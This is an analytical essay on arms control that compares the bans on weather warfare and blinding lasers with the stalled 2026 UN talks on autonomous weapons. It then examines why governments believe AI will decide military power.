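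Scandal helps explain the timing of the ban. Critics objected less to the injuries rainmaking caused than to the secrecy and the misuse of science. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, called it "grotesquely immoral" to turn knowledge meant for human welfare into a weapon. Doolin, by contrast, said he would rather an enemy stopped him with a rainstorm than with bombs. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified to Pell's committee, feared that a broad ban would remove a relatively humane weapon and leave the deadlier ones. Angry senators forced the executive to study the question but did not persuade it to accept their terms, since Ford's first position would still have allowed the kind of rainmaking that had caused the outcry.

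Diplomacy did more to bring about an agreement. Kissinger guessed that the Soviet leaders had wanted something to sign at the summit, or that they feared American technology was ahead of theirs. He thought it less likely that they had made a discovery and wanted to keep the United States from following. Once Moscow had gone to the UN, Washington had a reason to negotiate that was unrelated to the merits of rainmaking.

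Uncertainty about future weapons was a reason both to support a ban and to oppose one. Pell told the Pentagon's witnesses that he worried about what might come after rainmaking, such as the power to steer a hurricane or set off an earthquake, rather than rainmaking itself. The Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban because a breakthrough might make them regret it. The compromise covered much of what Pell feared, including changes to the ionosphere, which the Pentagon had thought might prove significant. States can evidently renounce the use of a weapon whose eventual value they do not know, at least while it remains remote and they may continue the research.

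Low perceived value was thus probably necessary for this ban, but not sufficient. Governments had stopped believing that weather warfare would be decisive before they negotiated, so the case does not show them giving up a weapon they considered decisive. It is better evidence that such beliefs can fade. This one faded in the 27 years between Kenney's prediction and Kissinger's memo, although it did not disappear entirely. In 1996 a US Air Force study proposed that American forces could "own the weather" by 2025.

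### The limits of the comparison with AI

People now make similar predictions about AI, but AI already works in many uses. A commander can count the vehicles that a drone has hit, or time how long a program takes to search a set of satellite pictures. By contrast, after five years of Operation Popeye, nobody could tell the air force how much extra rain it had caused. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems may still disappoint their buyers, but they will probably have a measurable effect.

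The comparison is closer for the forecast that advanced AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Like the talk of steered hurricanes, that forecast concerns abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated in war. But AI has improved quickly, whereas a meteorologist told Fleming in 2004 that the basic problems of cloud physics had not changed much over the years.

ENMOD is more useful as a model for the form a limit on AI might take. It restricts hostile use but not the technology itself, so farmers and water authorities have continued to seed clouds. American officials chose this approach because they could not tell military research from civilian research, which is also difficult with AI. However, the approach lets a party keep developing the capability and break its promise when the stakes are high enough. Kissinger expected this, telling his colleagues that in a major war both Washington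 and Moscow would have to reassess their positions.

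## Why were blinding lasers banned while talks on autonomous weapons stalled?

The parties to the CCW considered blinding lasers and autonomous weapons under the same rule, which lets a single state block a decision. They banned the lasers in less than three weeks when they met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995. In November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, they met in Geneva and failed to agree to start negotiations. The contrast supports the view that military value decides which weapons states will limit, but other differences between the two weapons also made the lasers easier to ban.

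### The campaign against blinding lasers

The eye's lens focuses a laser beam onto such a small spot on the retina that a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy the tissue there, and no surgeon can repair it. Many military lasers are infrared and therefore invisible, so the victim has no reason to blink or look away. By the 1980s armies owned thousands of lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and any of them could injure an eye by accident. Some forces had also begun to aim lasers at eyes on purpose. The Royal Navy took a laser to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots but never used it in action.

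Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that states treat laser attacks on people's eyes as unlawful. They did so at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross movement every few years. The proposal did not lead to negotiations, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the question itself. It held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with experts who included soldiers, lawyers, laser specialists, eye doctors and psychologists.

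The ICRC needed the medical experts' evidence because it was hard to argue that soldiers, who may lawfully kill an enemy, should not be allowed to blind him. The US Army's lawyers followed that reasoning in 1988 when they concluded that laser weapons for use against people would be lawful. The experts told the ICRC that bullets and shell fragments seldom blind a person completely, whereas a laser built to blind would do so almost every time it worked, and that adults who suddenly lose their sight often become severely depressed. Blinding a soldier permanently also adds little military advantage, since a soldier dazzled for a few minutes cannot aim either.

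In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure titled "Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?" Many readers would have known the pictures of gassed soldiers walking in line, each with a hand on the shoulder of the man in front. The comparison gave campaigners an image of victims for a weapon that had hardly any victims yet. If anything, it understated the harm from lasers, because most men blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight within weeks.

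By 1995 companies had begun to sell blinding lasers. Norinco, a Chinese state arms manufacturer, was offering a portable laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs. The sales literature listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes at two to three kilometres among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser called the Laser Countermeasure System. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical sights, but it could also blind the person looking through them. Human Rights Watch publicised this and other American laser programmes in May 1995.

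American officials had resisted a ban, partly because they feared it would lead to limits on other military lasers. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the policy, announcing that his department would prohibit the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. He also defended the armed forces' other lasers as vital. Members of Congress and veterans' groups had pressed him to act, but the Chinese weapon probably gave the Pentagon a military reason to support a ban. American forces depended on pilots and on gunners looking through optical sights, so they had much to lose if cheap blinding lasers spread. In October the army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System.

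The protocol that the Vienna conference adopted on 13 October stays close to Perry's formula. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their ...", to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Each qualification protects something that armies wanted to keep:

- The words "specifically designed" leave out rangefinders and target markers, even those powerful enough to blind.
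- The word "permanent" leaves out dazzlers. American troops later used green ones to warn drivers approaching checkpoints in Iraq.
- "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or the eye behind ordinary glasses. An army may therefore attack a tank's optical sight with a laser even if the gunner is looking through it.

A separate article exempts blindness caused incidentally by the lawful use of lasers, but the parties must take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding anyone with the lasers they keep. An earlier Swedish draft would have prohibited deliberately damaging eyesight with a laser, including by turning a rangefinder on an enemy's face. Under the final text, the army of a soldier who did this would violate only the weaker duty to take precautions.

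### How much armies gave up

Human Rights Watch and Crootof both treat the blinding laser as a weapon that armies could do without, but the political scientist Charli Carpenter holds that it had considerable utility. Several points support her view. A laser beam arrives instantly and silently, and the weapon needs a power supply but no ammunition. A blinded soldier will not return to the fight, and somebody has to lead him away. Fear of the weapon could have made whole units reluctant to use their binoculars. Two of the world's largest armed forces were also developing such lasers, which suggests that they saw some military value in them.

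The Pentagon's behaviour in 1995 suggests that it did not value blinding lasers very highly. It went from resisting a ban to cancelling its own programme within a few months, and defence ministries rarely give up equipment they are counting on so quickly. No army was known to have issued the lasers widely or trained its troops to rely on them.

Blinding lasers could be useful to an army and still not be worth having if its enemies had them too. Goggles block only the wavelengths they are designed for, so even a rich army could not fully protect its troops. A leading power decided that it would lose more than it gained if the weapon spread, and this explains the ban better than the idea that states were giving up a useless weapon. Nixon's government had reasoned similarly about germ weapons.

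### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The instructions to the expert group on autonomous weapons changed slowly. In December 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and added that this did not prejudge the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions, so governments could keep discussing what it should contain while disagreeing about which kind they wanted.

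Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, gave it a draft to work on, known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that technology would overtake the talks if states waited, as reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026).

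The group agreed its final report at the start of September 2026. In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock" on the Friday evening, so the official date is 4 September, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the agreement on Saturday. The states present accepted a shared description of the weapons, affirmed that the laws of war apply and that people must exercise control and judgement, and listed measures for reducing risks and holding people responsible. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the agreement had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The parties use the Review Conference to decide what the convention should do next. A machine transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the best public source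 for what governments wanted.

The description of autonomous weapons took the longest to settle. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. At the group's closing session, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stressed that the agreed version depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If officers find a particular tank formation and fire a missile at it, the missile falls outside the description because the officers chose the targets. A drone sent to attack any tanks it finds in a valley is covered, since the drone selects the targets.

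Agreement came only after American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The deleted passages would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, states to consider ethics, and people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Xinhua has an obvious interest in embarrassing Washington, but *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, also reports that the two countries forced out the review of targets. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

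The Pentagon apparently found such safeguards acceptable, since its own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. In June 2026, however, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. American diplomats may therefore have been protecting their government's freedom to change its own rules as much as any particular weapon.

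### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. The governments' positions were far apart before it opened.

A group of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, France, Germany and Italy, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting. The conference chair proposed two years of negotiation on a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving its legal status open, a campaigner told Reuters (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). France and Germany backed both a strict mandate and a looser one,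 perhaps because they expected the first to fail.

Russia had been the most direct. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law fully covered weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion and each state to decide for itself how people should control the weapons. He also said the weapons had considerable advantages, though he presented these as a way to reduce the harm done in war. At the same meeting, the American delegate praised the group's progress and asked for it to continue its work under a mandate of several years, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

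China's delegate said little, but supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and called for a mandate that every party could accept. In 2018 China had told the expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But it defined them very narrowly, as machines that, among other traits, nobody could switch off once started and that could teach themselves to go beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have required China to give up little.

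The opposition extended beyond Russia and the United States. Israel also argued that existing law was enough. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. India said states should not stigmatise emerging technologies and asked for further deliberation.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and traces the changes to the key sentence. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies in places on what delegates told each other in the corridors, but the account gives a specific sequence of events.

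| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the activity and its result were in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
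| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The promise of a treaty disappeared |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal status was left for later |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

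The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the mandate just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Under it, states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

Reactions to the result differed. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome was a small advance on earlier mandates. The mandate returned to the verb used in 2021, but it now required the parties to produce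 an instrument rather than only "possible measures" or "elements". The United States did not get the five years it had sought, or a promise that the result would be non-binding. But any state can still prevent the instrument from becoming a treaty, and the majority had asked for a process that would be harder to stall.

### Why the outcomes differed

The consensus rule explains how Russia could block a majority in 2026, but not why no state blocked the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. At the Vienna conference that month, the same states, under the same rule, also tried to tighten the convention's rules on landmines, but they failed and had to resume the following year. Dozens of armies had landmines in their arsenals and defence plans, while blinding lasers were mostly prototypes and samples at arms fairs.

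This supports the claim that a weapon's value matters, but it does not separate the effect of value from that of deployment. An army would find it hard to give up even a mediocre weapon once it had built its training and plans around it. In 2026, autonomous weapons were somewhere between lasers and landmines in how widely they had been deployed. The Straits Times reported that soldiers had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in select cases but not yet on a wide scale. That left some deployment for a ban to prevent, though less than there had been with lasers.

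The availability of substitutes may have mattered most. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle an enemy, destroy his optics or shoot him. A drone with a human pilot can likewise replace an autonomous one for many purposes, but there may be no permitted alternative when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link or an attack comes too fast for a person to react. Armies could more easily give up autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots wants a complete ban on these, and an army could accept it while still using autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks. Such a ban would resemble Protocol IV more closely than anything the Geneva conference discussed in its final hours.

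Protocol IV defines banned lasers by what they were designed to do, so governments knew that it did not cover their rangefinders. The description of autonomous weapons is based on what a system can do. This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the rules by selling a drone as remotely piloted with its software for independent attack switched off. But it also covers far more equipment, and may include weapons that governments have owned for years, such as defences that shoot down missiles automatically.

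An agreement can cover a weapon without banning it, however. France's delegate described the agreed elements as prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. A broad description of the weapons covered is therefore less threatening than it looks, provided that governments trust the later negotiation to keep the list of prohibitions short. Russia and the United States evidently preferred not to rely on that. The Pentagon did not face this risk with Protocol IV, because the American government had settled on the wording it could accept before the conference met.

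Violations of a ban on blinding lasers are also easier to detect than violations of a ban on autonomous weapons. A laser leaves a characteristic injury on the retina, and many soldiers blinded in one battle would be hard to explain any other way. Even so, the evidence may not show who fired the laser. In 1997 an American naval officer suffered an eye injury while photographing a Russian merchant ship from a Canadian helicopter near Seattle. The Pentagon found the injury consistent with a laser but could not tie it to the ship. An investigator may not even know that a ban on autonomous weapons has been violated, since the wreckage of a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The proof would be in software and records that the attacking army controls.

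Public pressure was the only advantage the autonomous weapons talks had over the laser talks. The laser campaign was small and relied mainly on the ICRC, a few governments, Human Rights Watch and veterans' groups. By 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as a deadline, and Pope Leo XIV had called for action. The talks stalled despite this greater pressure. Pressure probably matters most when it reaches the government blocking agreement. In 1995 that was the US government, and members of Congress could demand answers from the Pentagon. Campaigners in 2026 had no comparable way to influence the Russian government.

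World politics may also explain part of the contrast. The laser talks took place a few years after the end of the Cold War, when the major powers were cooperating on several arms treaties. Le Poidevin reported that the 2026 talks took place amid geopolitical tension and European withdrawals from the landmine treaty. The CCW has also restricted so little since the mid-1990s that it might have failed with autonomous weapons even if armies had thought them fairly unimportant. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Guardian noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did agree rules in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, but they failed to restrict cluster munitions, which are much less promising than AI.

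The votes also do not reliably show which states want the weapons. France and Germany have large arms industries and were rearming against Russia, yet they joined the call for a negotiating mandate. They presumably expected to keep most of the autonomous weapons they wanted under whatever rules emerged. Governments can value a weapon and still want limits on it if they think the limits will bind their rivals. The American and Russian refusals show that two leading military powers did not want binding limits on these terms. They are weaker evidence that either government thinks autonomous weapons are decisive, since both argued that existing law was sufficient.

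### Acting early, and acting elsewhere

The events of 1995 partly support Human Rights Watch's argument that the greater potential of autonomous weapons makes an early ban more urgent. Blinding lasers were easier to renounce because armies had not yet organised themselves around them. That becomes less true of autonomous weapons each year as they improve and spread. In den Bosch's warning in March that states could soon be too late rests on the same reasoning. But this argument appeals mainly to governments that expect to suffer from a weapon, and one that expects to gain from it may see the same facts as a reason to wait until its lead has grown.

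The laser case also suggests that such a government might change its mind if its own forces were threatened. The Pentagon accepted a ban the same year a Chinese company began selling a cheap weapon that could blind American pilots. Autonomous drones may become just as easy to buy, and armed groups or minor powers could then use them against the states that now resist a treaty. It is hard to say whether those states would then want limits or only better defences. Troops can shoot down a drone, but they had no reliable protection against lasers of unknown wavelength.

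The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer partly blame the campaign against autonomous weapons for the stalled talks. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, they compared its strategy with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that campaigners had copied those successes without adapting them to a very different problem. Landmines can be photographed beside their victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it leaves no distinctive wound. Rosert and Sauer also distrust the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because it would lose its force if the machines improved. They would rather have campaigners argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, and ask for a duty to keep people in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

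Campaigners have since moved in that direction. The Stop Killer Robots briefing of August 2026 calls for rules centred on meaningful human control and describes weapons that target people as an ethical problem as well as a legal one. Many governments also accepted the idea of human control, and the September text includes a version of it. The talks still stalled, so a better argument was not enough. Rosert and Sauer's criticism helps explain why a campaign with so much support caused so little alarm in the governments that mattered. People can easily imagine and fear being blinded, but they need an explanation of how a drone that aims itself differs from one that a person aims.

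The majority could also bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, agree. Stop Killer Robots had already counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, although some of them might hesitate to defy Russia and the United States openly. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the work between different forums. After the CCW produced only modest new rules on landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated their own treaty outside it within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

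## Where does the belief that AI will decide military power come from?

Russia and the United States showed that they wanted to keep their options open on autonomous weapons when they refused binding limits in Geneva. The belief that AI will decide wars, or which country dominates the others, is a much stronger claim. It is also much older than the Geneva talks. American defence planners held a version of it in the early 1980s.

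### From Strategic Computing to the AI commission

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a ten-year plan called Strategic Computing to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA planned to demonstrate the technology with a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic co-pilot for the air force and a system to help the navy manage battles. The programme cost about $1 billion over the following decade. Japan had begun its own "fifth generation" computer project the year before, and American officials feared falling behind. DARPA also hoped that intelligent machines would help against massed forces, when the Soviet bloc had far more tanks in Europe than NATO.

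A similar hope returned in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an initiative that he expected to become a third "offset strategy". An offset makes up for an enemy's numbers with better technology. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own, so Robert Work, the deputy secretary, looked for the next advantage in autonomous systems and in closer teamwork between soldiers and machines. He wanted to strengthen conventional deterrence.

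In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI a "strategic technology" and said the major developed countries were already treating it as one. Only one short section deals mainly with the armed forces, and there the council asked for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. The other sections cover subjects such as farming, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. The targets for 2030 include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much. The government evidently saw AI first as a source of economic growth and expected military strength to come with it.

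Six weeks later, on the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, but people who quote him usually leave that out. A talk to students is poor evidence of what the Russian general staff believed, yet foreign officials and commentators have repeated the line about ruling the world ever since as proof that Russia had joined a race.

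The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the fullest official statement of the belief in the United States. Congress created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Work was his deputy. Its final report, published in March 2021, warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and urged the armed forces to be ready for AI-enabled war by 2025. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not trust Russia or China to comply with one.

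Between 1983 and 2021, AI changed almost completely, from rules that programmers wrote by hand to neural networks that learn from data, but the expectation that it would decide military power changed much less. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the belief never depended on evidence, while a believer could answer that by 2021 computers could do much of what DARPA had hoped for, so the planners of 1983 were wrong only about the timing.

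### What governments say now

In its January 2026 memo, the Department of War called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". It told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, so it is unclear how much unintended behaviour commanders should accept. The department wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. One of its seven leading projects would use AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

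In that memo, the department called the speed at which its forces adopt and update AI "decisive." On this view, the advantage goes to whoever puts AI software to use fastest, and merely owning it gives no advantage. The U.S. Navy takes a similar view in its strategy, which its acting secretary, Hung Cao, described as a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet that makes faster and better decisions.

China's equivalent term is "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from journals linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It traces the idea to three stages of modernisation that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. The PLA first acquires enough modern weapons, then connects them to produce and share data, and finally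 uses AI to manage the data and automate the weapons. The goal is a world-class military by the middle of the century. A professor at China's National University of Defense Technology has written of opening a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does. Officers also have good reason to praise a policy so closely identified with Xi. The articles are more convincing where they admit problems, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the defence analyst Tang notes that China's five-year plan of March 2026 is the first of the Xi era to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. But he also reads its repetition of older goals as a sign that earlier reforms fell short, especially the effort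 to bring civilian technology into the armed forces.

Russia has published much less. In June 2025 Putin announced that unmanned systems would have their own branch of the armed forces, and the Russian delegate's remarks in Geneva about the advantages of AI weapons were about their use in battle, not about ruling the world. European members of NATO tend to present AI as one part of a stronger force. When Britain published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, the government promised to make the army ten times more lethal by using AI alongside drones, long-range weapons, air defence and more soldiers. The strongest claims therefore come from the two countries with the largest AI industries.

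### How AI might win a war

Official strategies devote much more space to the importance of AI than to how it would bring victory. Six mechanisms by which it could do so recur in these strategies and in related research.

The belief comes partly from the expectation that AI will speed up decisions in combat. American and Chinese officers describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. Officers of a Chinese air defence brigade have proposed that headquarters post a running list of targets and let software assign each one to the most suitable weapon, much as a taxi app sends out cars. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre imagines a "singularity" in warfare, when people can no longer keep up with the fighting.

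Faster decisions can determine the outcome of a war only if decision-making is what slows an army down. Chinese logistics researchers cited by Wang and colleagues consider the speed of supply a critical bottleneck, and software cannot make up for shells that have not arrived. The decisions must also be good. Wang and colleagues judged that AI was well suited to spotting and classifying targets, but that the models of late 2025 were too brittle for complicated tactical choices. Models have improved since then, so that judgement may not last.

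The belief comes partly from the prospect of using cheap drones in large numbers. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, which limits how many an army can fly at once. Software that flies the drones removes this limit. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single operator could control more than 200 drones. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND scenario in which 950 simple drones defeat a force of better ones. The scenario uses a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. The best-known model of that kind is Lanchester's square law, which measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with. By this law, 300 drones would have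 to be about ten times as effective as their opponents to match 950.

The law assumes that every drone can reach and attack any enemy. If jamming or terrain breaks the swarm into small groups, the advantage shrinks. To win a war this way, a country would also have to replace its losses faster than the enemy could, and the enemy would have to lack a cheap defence. The conclusion is awkward for believers in American dominance, because China leads the world in producing cheap drones. The offset strategies were supposed to use quality to defeat larger forces, but here AI helps the larger force. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) therefore advise American forces to look for ways to use mass themselves, and say those forces may have to change how they traditionally operate.

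**Better intelligence.** AI can combine radar, satellite pictures and intercepted signals into a single account of where the enemy is. At the extreme, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines could no longer hide. For that to happen, detection would have to improve faster than concealment, and AI helps with both. The paper also describes a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions. Even a very good search might not be enough against a nuclear power, since a handful of missed missiles could still destroy the attacker's cities.

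**Cyber operations.** In March 2025 Mitre (2025), also of RAND, asked US senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to suppose that a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. He warned that AI this capable might allow a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate in kind. Such a strike would settle a war only if the damage lasted despite the victim's repairs and the victim had no other way to hit back. A country whose networks have collapsed may still have working missiles. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix weaknesses first, although Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and waterworks often run old software that goes unpatched for years.

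**Faster weapons research.** Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect it to speed up every kind of military innovation. The Department of War has a more immediate project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Engineers would still have to test a design, build factories for it and train people to use it. Quicker thinking shortens those steps only in part, so the gain would be less decisive than if ideas were the main constraint.

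**Economic growth.** AI agents that do the work of skilled employees would let a country turn capital into labour, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, and the country with the most advanced chips could run the most agents. This mechanism is the slowest but perhaps the best supported by history, since the side with the larger economies won both world wars. It depends on the war lasting long enough for new production to affect the outcome, and on the lead in AI producing a lasting lead in output, which rivals would try to prevent by copying the technology.

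Most of these conditions depend on the enemy as much as on the technology. AI could make an army much better at all six things and still not decide a war against an opponent that improved at the same rate.

### The claim of a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect much more from advanced AI than victory in a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as an advantage sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country might win a regional war with better drones and still fall far short of this, unable to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons don't give any country this kind of advantage either, even though several countries could use them to destroy one another.

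In Bostrom's argument, the value of a lead depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to something far greater. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up usually arrived within a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the AI transition took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side, and a lead of a few months would matter little. If it took days or weeks, the same lead could be decisive, because the leader might finish before anyone else had begun, and its AI could then invent whatever was needed to stay ahead.

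Hendrycks and colleagues explain how progress might become that fast. Suppose a company builds an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They describe two advantages the winner could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove nuclear deterrence, perhaps by letting the state locate all its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down any missiles they fired back.

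RAND's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, is more cautious. Mitre told the senators that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" and give a large advantage to whoever developed it first. He presented this as one of five problems to plan for rather than a forecast. Another was that AGI might cause a broader shift in the building blocks of military power, such as the balance between hiding and finding. In that case, he said, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.

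### Slow adoption, imitation and countermeasures

Armies usually take a long time to adopt new technology. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, assesses AI by the four components of a revolution in military affairs: new technology, new weapons systems, new ways of fighting and new organisations. A laboratory breakthrough provides only the first of these. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, has said his department historically under-deployed AI. Soldiers may also trust a system too little to use it or too much to notice its mistakes, and CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that either problem could deprive American forces of the advantages they expect.

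This objection is persuasive about drones, targeting software and command systems, which thousands of people must learn to use. It is less persuasive about Mitre's wonder weapon, because a small team could launch a cyberattack without retraining an army.

Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it is far less obvious that it could dominate one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a wide gap, and a rival can narrow it by training its own model on a better model's answers or by stealing the better model. Experts generally placed AI companies' computer security in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can resist the most capable governments. Improving on this will take far longer than a few months.

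The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American controls on chip exports. *Decisive Economic Advantage* accepts that many people saw this as proof that the leaders would always lose their lead, but argues that two countries with the same model will not get the same economic benefit from it if one has far more chips to run it on. A country that stole an exact copy of a leading model might therefore still be behind.

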